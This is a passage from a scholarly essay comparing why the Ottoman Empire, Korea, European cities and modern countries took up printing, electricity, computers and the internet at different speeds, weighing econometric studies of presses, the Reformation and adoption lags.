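Başaran's evidence refutes the old claim that scholars and calligraphers were inherently opposed to printing. But all of it comes from 1727 or later, and most of it from the nineteenth century. By then a chief mufti had declared printing lawful, and the state was paying scholars to take part. A scholar in 1500 had neither the ruling nor the pay, so we cannot infer his opinion of printing from what a salaried editor thought three centuries later.

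### Comparing the explanations

Coşgel and colleagues argue that the sultans were protecting the authority of religious scholars. Scholars taught face to face, and a student could teach a text to others only after reading it aloud and explaining it to his teacher's satisfaction. Printed books threatened this arrangement, and with it the scholars' value to the sultan in legitimising his rule. On this account, the sultan relaxed the rules in the 1720s because scholars had become less valuable to him and provincial notables more so. As evidence of the scholars' decline, Coşgel and colleagues report that five families supplied 12 of the 42 chief muftis of the seventeenth century. That figure shows that a few families held a large share of the appointments to the highest post, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary believers still respected their local preacher or judge.

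The exclusion of religious subjects, which lasted until 1802, is stronger evidence for their theory. Religious books were the most popular kind, so a government interested only in revenue would have allowed them first. The Ottoman government instead allowed dictionaries and atlases and held back the texts that scholars taught, as a government protecting its scholars would.

The same exclusion would have protected copyists, who earned much of their living from religious books. Count Luigi Marsigli, who knew the Ottomans well as an enemy and a prisoner, denied that they had banned printing. He wrote that they had turned away Christian and Jewish printers to protect the livelihoods of Istanbul's copyists. His figure of 90,000 copyists is hard to believe for a city of several hundred thousand people, but his account is still useful because he attributed this motive to the Turks themselves. However,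 Sabev, in the earlier study, knew of no Ottoman document that confirmed this motive.

Demand for books was probably weak. Coşgel and colleagues cite estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of Ottoman subjects could read in about 1800, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in sixteenth-century Western Europe. They add that printing itself may have raised literacy in Europe. The small Jewish and Armenian communities still supported presses in the same cities, so a small number of readers cannot be the whole explanation unless Muslim readers had less use for printed books.

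One reason was the difficulty of printing in Arabic type. Most Arabic letters join their neighbours and change shape according to their position in the word, so a printer needs several versions of each letter, and adjoining letters have to meet exactly. Printers in Italy had produced a book in Arabic type by 1514, so the problem could be solved. But the extra work made each book more expensive to prepare, and that cost was hard to recover in a small market. Müteferrika's books were at first much more expensive than manuscripts, so they lacked the main advantage of printing in Europe, which was a lower price.

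Some readers preferred manuscripts even when printed books were cheaper. In the 1670s the French scholar Antoine Galland saw an Istanbul bookseller struggling to sell a printed copy of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*, while handwritten copies sold at far higher prices. The Medici press in Rome had printed the book in 1593, and an eighteenth-century inventory lists 810 unsold copies, along with 1,967 of Euclid's geometry. These editions are not a fair test of printing in general because they came from abroad and the Avicenna contained many errors. A few religious officials bought the Avicenna anyway. Attachment to manuscripts was not limited to Muslims. Greek monasteries and schools in the empire kept copying religious books by hand into the nineteenth century, partly because they suspected Western editions of Catholic bias.

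The years after 1727 offer a partial test of whether a ban had been the main obstacle to printing. Coşgel and colleagues count only 33 books from the Ottoman Turkish press in the rest of the eighteenth century, fewer than one every two years. In the decade after the government founded its newspaper press in 1831, printers published 278, or about 28 a year. The long delay suggests that low demand and high costs mattered at least as much as the law. This isn't proof, because the government still chose who could print and kept the most popular subjects off the market for 75 years. Even in the 1830s, only 22 per cent of new books were religious. Much of the growth came from the state's need for textbooks, newspapers and official publications.

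No single explanation fits all of this evidence. Restrictions on minorities kept the people with the best printing skills out of the Arabic-script market. Low expected gains plausibly explain why no Muslim is known to have applied before Müteferrika and why so few followed him. Concern for scholars' authority, copyists' income or both best explains why religious books had to wait until 1802.

### Firearms and the charge of conservatism

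In about 1560, Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq, the Habsburg ambassador to the sultan, wrote that no nation was readier than the Turks to adopt useful foreign inventions, such as cannon and mortars. But he said they would not print books, because they believed that their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. He said they also refused to put up public clocks, which would have reduced the authority of the muezzins who called people to prayer.

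By then most Janissaries carried firearms, and the army had specialised artillery units and foreign technical advisers. This record rules out a general dislike of new or Christian inventions. It helps less in choosing between the remaining explanations, because guns differed from the press in several ways at once. They offered an immediate gain, and a sultan who refused them risked losing his next war to a rival who had them. Refusing the press carried no comparable military risk. Guns also posed no threat to the scholars' teaching. We would therefore expect this contrast whether the deciding factor was the authority at stake, the expected gain or competition.

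Public clocks are a better comparison, since they had little military value and, in Busbecq's account, met the same kind of resistance as printing. They support the idea that the authority of religious officials mattered. But his account is weak evidence, because it is a single remark by a foreigner reporting other people's reasons.

According to Coşgel and colleagues, the government was slow to issue guns to provincial cavalry partly because it wanted to keep guns out of the countryside, though early guns were also awkward to use on horseback. The state could thus welcome a technology for its own use while trying to keep it from others.

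### Metal type in Korea

Korean officials printed with metal type about two centuries before Gutenberg. Yi Gyu-bo, a statesman who died in 1241, recorded that the government had used cast type to supply its offices with 28 copies of a book on ritual. The court had fled from the Mongols to Ganghwa Island, and the officials responsible for ceremonies had left their copy behind. None of the 28 copies survives, and the oldest surviving book printed with metal type is *Jikji*, a collection of Buddhist teachings that monks at a temple in Cheongju printed in 1377.

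In 1403 King Taejong founded a royal type foundry. According to the official account, he did so because a good ruler and his officials had to read widely, few books arrived from China, and woodblocks wore out and could never cover every title. Craftsmen carved each character in wood, pressed it into fine sand and filled the hollow with molten bronze. Within months they had made several hundred thousand pieces of type. A new set in 1434, under Taejong's son Sejong, fitted together so well that printers could produce about 40 sheets a day, twice as many as before. They laid paper over the inked type and rubbed the back by hand rather than using a press.

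Korean printers used metal type for a different purpose than European printers did. A carved woodblock holds one page permanently, so a printer can store it and make more copies when people want them. Type is more useful for printing small numbers of many different books, which a government needs to train officials. In 1434, Sejong's government planned 500 or 600 copies of a long Chinese history, a large print run by Korean standards and about the size of one of Müteferrika's editions. When the court wanted to reach ordinary people, as with an illustrated book of moral examples that same year, it used woodblocks.

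The writing system, which historians often cite, only partly explains this limited use. Educated Koreans wrote in Chinese, which requires thousands of different characters, so a set of type was extremely expensive. But commercial publishers in China and Japan sold large numbers of books in similar scripts, mostly printed from woodblocks, so the script does not explain why Korea had so little commercial publishing of any kind. Sejong also introduced an easier alternative in 1446, the alphabet now called Hangul, and royal printers were using metal type for it by the following year. Officials and scholars continued to write in Chinese because their examinations and status depended on it.

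State control is part of the answer. In 1577 some residents of Seoul got officials' permission to print the court gazette with movable type, and they sold it to government offices and gentlemen. A few months later King Seonjo happened to see a copy. The royal annals record his anger that private people were publishing state business, which foreigners might read, and the authorities punished about thirty of those involved. The printers had the skills and customers they needed, but the king stopped them. Because they printed political news, the case does not show that he would also have suppressed a private edition of a Chinese classic.

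The size of the market is harder to judge. Officials proposed a bookshop for Seoul several times in the first half of the sixteenth century, but none of the proposals was carried out. The proposals suggest that some readers had trouble finding books, and the court's failure to act on them shows that it did not consider the problem urgent. The government gave many of its books to officials and schools, which left less business for private publishers. Commercial printing remained small until the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when publishers began to sell popular fiction in Hangul, again mostly printed from woodblocks.

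### What two cases can establish

Korea's government evaluated metal type, improved it repeatedly and adapted it to the training of officials, but wanted little else from it. This is a counterexample to the idea that an institution with the right technology and skills will use the technology widely. The Ottoman state responded differently to guns and books, which contradicts the idea that each society has a fixed attitude to invention. Both ideas are universal claims, so one well-documented case is enough to disprove each.

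Two cases are too few to rank the five drivers. Korea and the Ottoman Empire differed in religion, script, printing method and system of government, and both differed from Western Europe in all of these. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, might explain the results. Comparisons within a single state are more useful because they hold some conditions constant. Jewish, Armenian and Muslim readers in Istanbul lived under the same sultan, but their scripts, legal positions and contacts with printers abroad differed, so several possible causes still varied together. To separate these causes, researchers need many places that received the same technology at about the same time and differed in measurable ways.

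## Statistical tests on Europe's printing cities

The European cities that acquired a press by 1500 differed in size, wealth, government and, before long, religion. Economists have used these differences to measure how printing affected a city's religion, laws and growth. Few of their studies examine why a city acquired a press, and none records when the city's council or bishop first used print. The studies are therefore better evidence of why a ruler might have feared or welcomed printing than of what made institutions ready for it.

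### Presses and the spread of Protestantism

Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with a press were more likely to leave the Catholic Church. A simple count suggests they were not. Among the 756 central and western European cities in Rubin's 2012 draft, 30 per cent of those with a press by 1500 were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35 per cent of those without one.

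The count is misleading because printers chose where to settle. They preferred large cities, university towns and bishops' seats, where more people bought books. Bishops' seats were also more likely to stay Catholic, so the printers' choices could hide an effect of the press. Rubin therefore compared cities that were alike in population, government, access to water, region, distance from Luther's Wittenberg and several other respects. But some important differences went unrecorded, such as how many residents could read before printing arrived.

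To get around this problem, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Since most early printers came from Gutenberg's circle, cities near Mainz were more likely to have a press by 1500. If distance from Mainz had no other influence on religion, then any greater likelihood that nearby cities turned Protestant must have come from their presses.

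The method amounts to dividing one effect by another. Among the cities Rubin studied for 1560, doubling the distance from Mainz lowered the chance of having a press by about 12.7 percentage points. Rubin's results imply that doubling the distance also lowered the chance of being Protestant by about 5.5 points. Dividing 5.5 by 12.7 gives 0.43, so having a press raised the chance of being Protestant by roughly 43 points. The table shows Rubin's own estimates, in percentage points, for three dates.

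| Protestant by | Cities compared | Effect of a press, comparing similar cities | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 200 | 0.1 | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 361 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 316 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

The published article's summary gives an effect of at least 29 points for 1600, while the draft's gives 52.1 points for 1530. Most of the gap comes from the difference in dates. Rubin suggests the effect shrank because more cities acquired presses, politics mattered more as the century went on, and the Catholic Church won some places back.

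Rubin attributes the difference between the last two columns mainly to the Church's early enthusiasm for printing, which drew presses to places where Catholicism was strong. The Mainz estimates also depend most on small cities, because a large one such as Cologne would probably have attracted a printer wherever Gutenberg had worked. They may therefore provide little evidence about what a press did in a big city.

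The size of these effects is also uncertain. When Rubin used a statistical method designed for yes-or-no causes, such as having a press or not, the results were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 became negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2019) drew on the same data about presses and religion and put the effect on adopting Lutheranism by 1530 at 29 points. The evidence that presses helped the early Reformation is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much they helped.

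### When distance from Mainz would mislead

The Mainz instrument fails if cities near Mainz had some reason other than printing to become Protestant. Even a small effect would matter, because the method divides it by 12.7 per cent, which multiplies it by about eight. If doubling the distance from Mainz lowered the chance of Protestantism by one percentage point for such a reason, the estimated effect of a press would be about eight points too high.

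The archbishop of Mainz was one of the princes who elected the Holy Roman Emperor, and his politics could have influenced his neighbours. Rubin checked whether distance from Mainz predicted a city's political status, access to water, growth before printing or whether it had a bishop, and found no clear relationship with any of them. These checks are reassuring, but they cover only differences Rubin could measure, and he used the instrument to address unmeasured ones.

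Another difficulty is that a city near Mainz was likely to have several printing towns close by, and its residents could buy pamphlets there even if it had no press of its own. Distance from Mainz would then affect a city's religion through other cities' presses. When Rubin counted any press within 10 or 20 miles of a city, the results were broadly similar, though distance from Mainz predicted less well whether a city had a press within that range.

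Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, makes a more general objection. Zhao doubts that distance from Mainz still limited access to printing technology in 1500, because by 1480 printers were working in more than 120 cities across what are now 12 countries. Nearby cities also tend to resemble one another, so any trait that clusters geographically will seem to depend on distance from many different points.

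Zhao showed the problem with a similar instrument, distance from Wittenberg. The economist Davide Cantoni had found that German cities nearer Wittenberg were more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Zhao repeated the analysis with 25 other places, including an arbitrary spot in the Black Forest, and got statistically significant results for 24 of them. Being closer to Rome or Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs, also appeared to make a city more likely to turn Protestant.

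Zhao then simulated a country in which an outcome depended entirely on distance from one point. In 94 per cent of trials, the outcome also appeared to depend on distance from another point chosen at random. The risk of such a false result is probably lower in real data, because the simulated outcome had no random variation to obscure a weak pattern. The results for Rome and Vienna are stronger evidence of the problem.

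Distance from Mainz has a better historical justification than distance from Wittenberg. Anyone could reprint a pamphlet by Luther, but casting type required someone who had learned how, so distance from Mainz plausibly affected where presses went. But that distance may also have been connected with religion in other ways, so Zhao's criticism stands on that point. A more convincing test would use changes in printing that were unrelated to a city's location.

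### Printers' deaths as accidents

In *New media and competition* (2019), Dittmar and Seabold found such changes in the deaths of printers. They were more interested in how many firms competed in a city than in whether it had a press. Their data cover every known book and pamphlet printed in Europe between 1454 and 1600, more than 295,000 publications from some 200 cities according to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019).

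Few of these publications were labelled as Protestant or Catholic. In a preliminary version, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), Dittmar and Seabold explain how they classified them using the long titles of the period. They took 459 authors whose religion they knew, identified the phrases that distinguished the two sides, and used those phrases to classify everyone else. "Sacrament of the altar", for example, suggested a Catholic author. The method correctly classified 86 per cent of the known authors.

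Competition was limited in most places. In the sixteenth century about 40 per cent of printing cities had only one firm, and firms in the other cities often agreed not to compete. Such agreements depended on the people who made them. In 1480 the two largest printers in Venice, Nicholas Jenson and Johannes de Colonia, formed a syndicate with several smaller firms, but it broke up after both men died within a year.

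A master printer's death also weakened his own firm, because his heirs seldom had his skills and contacts. An earlier paper from this research, *New media, competition and growth* (2015), reports that firms whose owners died produced much less, while the city as a whole produced more because new firms moved in. Dittmar and Seabold report in LSE Business Review that local book prices fell by 25 per cent when another firm entered a city.

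To study the Reformation, Dittmar and Seabold looked at competition among printers just before Luther's theses appeared in 1517, because printers may afterwards have moved to cities where Protestant books were selling well. Cities with more competing firms before 1517 later printed more Protestant works. This pattern held when the two researchers considered only the differences in competition that came from printers' deaths.

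Competition mattered partly because of how city councils bought printing. Most German councils opposed the reformers at first, and a council usually gave its official work to a single firm. That firm risked losing the work if it printed Luther. A rival without official orders had less to lose and could gain new customers by offering something different. In Strasbourg all five major firms, including one run by a committed Catholic, printed Protestant works.

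Dittmar and Seabold then asked whether Protestant printing changed city government. From the 1520s, many German cities passed Reformation laws, which reorganised worship and usually committed the city to public schooling and poor relief. The 2017 version compares 191 German-speaking cities. Cities whose output of Protestant works in 1518–1521 was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between cities) were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to have passed such a law by 1554. One of the four comparisons behind this range was not statistically significant.

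These figures are correlations, and a city already sympathetic to reform would both buy more pamphlets and be more likely to pass a law. Two findings make it less likely that prior sympathy explains the whole correlation. Before 1517, the religious works printed in cities that later passed laws were much like those printed elsewhere. In the 2019 version, Dittmar and Seabold also used printers' deaths to confirm the link between Protestant printing and legal change.

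The design still depends on assumptions. Cities with more printers also have more printers' deaths, so a fair comparison must account for how many firms each city already had. An epidemic could have killed a printer and also changed his neighbours' religious feelings. More competition also made other books cheaper, so some of its effect on city law may have come from a better-informed public rather than from Protestant pamphlets. Even so, the year of a printer's death is more plausibly a matter of chance than a city's location.

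### Competition where cities had little autonomy

An earlier version, *Media, markets and institutional change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015), found that competition among printers affected Protestant printing and legal change most in cities whose governments had the least legal autonomy from feudal lords.

One likely reason is that reformers in those cities had fewer alternatives. A self-governing council could bring in a sympathetic preacher, as Strasbourg's and Ulm's did, and he would spread the new ideas. In a city controlled by a lord, reformers were more likely to need printed works to win support before the authorities gave way. Those works appeared locally only if a printer would risk official displeasure. A lord or council could put pressure on a single printer who relied on its orders, but several competing printers were harder to control.

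The result could also have arisen because imperial cities, which answered directly to the emperor, were already so likely to accept the Reformation that additional printers could make little difference. Fifty of the 65 accepted it, at least for a time. Both explanations may be partly right, and the first would be more convincing if printers in lords' cities had left evidence of the pressure they faced.

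### City growth and merchants' manuals

Dittmar's 2011 study, which introduced the Mainz instrument, found that cities with a press by 1500 grew faster over the following century than similar cities without one, although they had not grown faster before printing arrived. This is evidence that a ruler who kept printers out gave up economic gains.

If presses made cities grow, cities near Mainz should have grown faster in the sixteenth century. Dittmar found such a pattern, but Rubin, in a draft paper, found none among 192 cities in regions where religion varied. Rubin interpreted this as suggesting that economic growth was not distorting the religious results. It also casts some doubt on the claim that presses made cities grow, although Rubin's estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

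Dittmar and Seabold narrowed the claim by asking which books mattered. They matched their records with a catalogue of 1,151 merchants' manuals, which taught commercial arithmetic, bookkeeping and ways to pay without cash. Cities that printed more of these manuals grew faster. In the 2017 version of their paper, other printing has almost no relationship with growth once they account for the manuals.

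Prosperous merchants may have bought more manuals, so Dittmar and Seabold again used printers' deaths as a test. The death of a printer who specialised in manuals brought new firms into that business, and the resulting differences in output also predicted city growth. Other printers' deaths had no such effect. The gains from printing therefore seem to have depended on what people printed, and a ruler who allowed only prayer books might have gained little.

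### Language, schools and censorship

Printing also changed which language people read. In *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023) found that only a third of works printed in the decade before the Reformation were in the vernacular, the everyday language of a region (German in most of the Empire).

Binzel and colleagues compared how printing changed in cities that became Protestant and cities that stayed Catholic. Before 1517 the two groups printed similar amounts in the vernacular. Over the next three decades, output of vernacular religious works rose more in Protestant cities than in Catholic ones, by a difference equal to 48 per cent of the pre-Reformation level. For non-religious works the difference was 26 per cent. Latin printing showed no such difference, so Protestant cities were not simply printing more of everything.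 They also opened many more German-language schools, beginning about two decades after the Reformation.

Catholic cities also printed more religious works in the vernacular. By 1558–1577 their output of these works was more than 50 per cent above its earlier level. In the first two decades, the increase was larger in Catholic cities close to a Protestant one. Binzel and colleagues conclude that religious competition made it harder for the Church to keep religious printing in Latin. Catholic writers may also have chosen German to answer their opponents, which would mean that the Church was adapting as well as losing control. Some printers may have been selling to Protestants in the next town. A count of titles by city cannot distinguish between these explanations.

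Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert tested the effects of censorship in *Freedom of the Press?* (2021), using digitised records of the books that the Catholic Church banned during the Counter-Reformation. They found that censorship reduced the printing of forbidden authors and slowed both the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities. Archival cases of smuggled and disguised books are therefore a poor guide to censorship's overall effect. If these estimates are right, Catholic rulers who controlled the press lost growth as well as paying the wages of censors and inspectors.

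### What the city studies reveal about uptake

The first step of Rubin's analysis estimates which cities had a press by 1500. A press was usually a private business, so its arrival in a city shows that someone expected to make a living from printing there and that nobody prevented it. It does not show that the council or the bishop had begun to use print.

Cities with a university were 37 to 43 percentage points more likely to have a press than otherwise similar cities without one, and cities with a bishop were 18 to 28 points more likely. Doubling a city's population added about 9 points. All three results fit expected gain as an explanation, because students, clergy and large populations bought books. The result for bishops also agrees with archival evidence that the Church was a willing customer of printers before it began to censor them.

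Skills are harder to separate from demand, since a university supplied both educated workers and customers. Boerner and colleagues found a better measure of skills in public mechanical clocks, which spread through European towns from the late thirteenth century. About 60 per cent of clockmakers came from metalworking trades, as did Gutenberg, a goldsmith. Towns that adopted clocks early were around 16 percentage points more likely to adopt the press.

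A town might have bought both a clock and a press because its leaders were rich or liked novelty. Cost was probably not the main obstacle, at least for clocks. In 1401 the small German town of Duisburg paid 10 gulden for its first clock and 60 to renovate its church tower roof. To account for the possible influence of local attitudes, a 2021 study by Boerner and colleagues used past solar eclipses as an instrumental variable for clocks, reasoning that eclipses had encouraged people to build astronomical devices. But eclipses might also have encouraged learning more generally, which would have attracted printers even without clocks. The study is therefore good evidence that existing knowledge helped a town acquire a press, but weaker evidence that the knowledge was specifically mechanical.

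Competition is tested the most thoroughly of the five drivers, but mostly in a different sense from the one used in theories of uptake. Dittmar and Seabold measured competition between printers for customers, not pressure from rival states. Competition between printers is closely tied to how hard printing is to control, because an authority can influence one firm more easily than five. The comparison of Catholic cities near and far from Protestant ones comes closer to testing rivalry between institutions, but it concerns the language of books rather than the decision to use print.

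None of these studies directly tests whether rulers resisted the press because their authority was at stake. Rubin's results show that printing could damage the Church's authority, and Dittmar and Seabold's show that it could help to change a city's laws. But by the time rulers could see these effects, many cities already had presses, and rulers were usually deciding what to let printers publish.

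A direct test of uptake would examine which local conditions predicted the date of each council's or bishop's first printed order. Surviving proclamations could supply some of the dates. Dittmar and Seabold have used them to identify official printers and found, for example, that a single printer produced every known proclamation from Munich between 1508 and 1517. Because so many single sheets have been lost, the test would have to distinguish councils that did not use print from those whose printed notices have not survived.

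## Adoption records for steam, electricity, computers and the internet

The location of early presses is a poor guide to how much councils and courts used print. Records for later technologies are more informative, because governments and companies counted ships, telephones, motors and computers year after year. Economists have used these counts to estimate when a technology reached each country and how heavily people there later used it. Which countries seem to have been ready often depends on which of these two estimates is used.

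### How economists date a technology's arrival

For most countries, nobody recorded when the first telephone or steamship came into use. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) therefore estimates adoption dates from the later growth in each technology's use. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

Their method relies on growth slowing with time. When a technology is new to a country, each improved version adds a lot to what people can do with it. Once many versions are in use, another adds little. Without a correction for output per person, their equation is:

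log of use = *a* + log of national output + *bt* + *k* · ln(*t* − *T*)

*t* is the current year, *T* is the year the technology arrived, and *a* is a constant that differs between countries. Five years after arrival, the last term grows by about *k*/5 a year, but after fifty years by only about *k*/50. If two countries' economies grow at similar rates but telephone use is rising much faster in one, that country probably got telephones later. Comin and Hobijn estimated *b* and *k* from American data, then found the *T* that best fitted each country's curve. The adoption lag is the time between the technology's invention and *T*.

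The average adoption lag was 45 years. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), reports an average of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter.

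Part of that fall occurs because the data end in 2003. Comin and Hobijn needed more than ten years of figures for each case, so a country that got the internet in 2000 is left out, which makes the internet's average lag look shorter. This is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because lags fell about as steeply among technologies invented before 1950, which had at least half a century to spread.

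The individual adoption dates are rough. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of countries and technologies but kept only 836. In nearly a third of the pairs, the curve placed adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention. This tended to happen where the data were noisy or began long after the technology arrived, or where a civil war or decolonisation had disrupted normal growth. The results are therefore less informative about countries in upheaval.

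### Arrival and intensity of use

A country that adopts a technology early does not necessarily go on to use it more intensively than later adopters. Comin and Hobijn estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan started 33 years after Argentina but went on to use these ships more intensively.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, estimated adoption lags and intensity of use (how much of a technology a country uses once it has arrived) for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, adoption lags converged as poorer countries got new technologies sooner after their invention, but those countries fell further behind in how intensively they used them.

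*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the records to 31 technologies. The table gives some of its estimates. The last column averages all countries with usable figures, rich and poor, so it understates how far the poorer ones lag.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
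| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

Fink and colleagues see signs that intensity has begun to converge for technologies invented after 1990. Their evidence comes from 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, which they measure by how many people live within range of a signal. This is closer to a measure of arrival than of use, since a farmer within range of a 4G mast may not own a phone that can connect to it. Large gaps remain for the internet and personal computers.

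First use is a poor measure of an institution's readiness. It shows that somebody obtained the technology and nobody stopped them, which may take only one enthusiast with a powerful supporter. By that measure, the Ottoman Empire adopted printing in its main language in 1729, although few books followed until the 1830s. Intensity of use is a better indicator of whether people had the money, skills and reasons to change how they worked, but it doesn't separate these factors. A poor country, for example, may use few cars because few people can afford them.

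### Why American factories took forty years to electrify

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the example of electric motors to explain why American companies' large purchases of computers had not clearly improved national productivity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restates his argument that a general-purpose technology yields little until people have developed its complements, such as new buildings, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, a process that usually takes decades.

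Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors replaced this system in three stages.

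At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let a mill draw power from a distant river, but it changed nothing about the work. It also saved little money, because fuel or electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of producing most goods.

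During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which a motor and a short shaft ran each group of machines. A manager could shut down one department while the rest kept working. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, and it remained common through the First World War.

Under unit drive, every machine had its own motor. The motors were expensive because each had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, so together they needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group. But unit drive let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Engineers reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent with the same machines and workers. The engineers were enthusiasts describing their own projects, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

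The next table uses the census figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*. Devine's figure for 1929 is slightly lower, at 78 per cent.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Share of those motors' power that ran on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

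Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883 and took more than thirty years to supply half of its power. By 1904 most observers already expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, blame the delay largely on existing factories, which still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914–1917, when prices fell in real terms. By then, utilities had largely escaped regulation by individual towns, so they could build regional networks and raise the money for large power stations.

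During the investment boom of the 1920s, companies built new factories around unit drive. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups.

Higher wages also gave employers a reason, separate from electrification, to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. After mass immigration from Europe ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think that electrification and higher wages reinforced each other. National figures cannot separate their effects, but comparing individual plants helps. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) examines North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds that manufacturers who electrified raised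 their productivity and output relative to those who did not. It also links delays in electrifying to power transmission and finance, which individual factory owners could do little about.

Electricity spread slowly for four decades, though it was very useful and nobody banned it. This supports the view that skills and organisation drive readiness, but it supports expected gain almost as well. An owner who kept his steam engine in 1905 may have understood electricity perfectly and decided to wait until his building wore out. In that case, he had evaluated the technology but was not yet ready to adapt to it.

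David found a similar pattern in offices. Companies put personal computers wherever they caused the least disruption, and often ended up with new data-entry and reporting tasks on top of the old routines. On one measure, electric motors took 25 years to rise from about 0.5 to 38 per cent of factory power, while computers took 18 years for the same rise in their share of the services that businesses got from their equipment. David warns against concluding that computers spread faster, because only the computer figures include improvements in quality.

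### Broad skills or leadership in invention

Engineers who redesign a cotton mill around electric motors need to understand both motors and cotton, but they don't need to be able to invent a motor. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, develops a similar idea into a theory of national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on which countries adapt to general-purpose technologies and use them at scale, whereas older theories focus on which country introduces the major inventions. He argues that the winners are those whose institutions train large numbers of ordinary engineers, because every industry has to adjust such a technology to its own work. A few outstanding laboratories can't do this for thousands of workplaces, even if they make a country a leader in invention.

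Computers are one of Ding's cases. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding argues that a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists allowed American employers to use computers in far more kinds of work, while Japan was less able to profit from its inventions.

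Comin and Hobijn estimate that Japan adopted technologies invented in the twentieth century about as soon after their invention as the United States did, so late arrival cannot explain why Japan gained less from computers. The difference would have to lie in how widely and how well people used them.

The timing fits Ding's account less well. David reports that American output per hour grew by only 0.83 per cent a year between 1988 and 1996, even more slowly than in the previous sixteen years, and that growth recovered only from about 1997. By then Japanese share and land prices had collapsed, which would have slowed Japan's economy whatever its supply of programmers. Skills may also follow use, because students are more likely to study computing where many employers want programmers. The case is better evidence of why the United States eventually benefited from computers than of why Japan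 fell behind.

Critics have also asked how Ding's theory accounts for politics. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Daniel Drezner calls his contribution "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Leaving out politics is a real gap, because governments decide how many engineers to train and whom to educate. A ruler who fears an educated public may keep schools and universities small. Decades later, a researcher would find a shortage of skills but might never learn that the ruler's concern for authority had caused it.

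### Political regimes and the internet

The internet is a more direct test of whether rulers resist technologies that threaten them. In *The Digital Divide*, Milner (2006) argued that groups who expect to lose from the internet try to block it, and that some political institutions make this easier. In an autocracy, the likely losers include the rulers. Milner notes in an earlier version of the article that the internet gives citizens uncensored information and lets them share it at no cost.

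Milner tested the argument with data from roughly 190 countries between 1991 and 2001. Democracies adopted the internet faster than autocracies, even after controlling for economic, technological, political and sociological factors. This is some of the best statistical evidence that a communication technology can spread more slowly when it threatens those in authority.

The argument that censorship explains why democracies adopted the internet faster would be stronger if they were faster only with communication technologies. In their earlier work on many technologies, Comin and Hobijn list the type of government and openness to trade among the most important influences on the speed of adoption. If democracies are also quicker to adopt tractors and steel furnaces, part of their lead with the internet probably has other causes, which may include better protection for investors or fewer state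 monopolies.

Milner's data also end early in the internet's spread. Stier argues in *Internet diffusion and regime type* that democracies had an advantage in adoption mainly in the early years, and that autocracies adopt the internet at comparable rates once its economic benefits outweigh the risk that it will encourage democracy.

Governments may also have found the internet easier to control over time. China has more internet users than any other country, and its government filters what they can read. A government that can block particular sites has less reason to keep the whole network out. European rulers similarly licensed presses and banned selected books rather than keeping printing out altogether. A country could then catch up in internet use even if its rulers were as worried about their authority as before.

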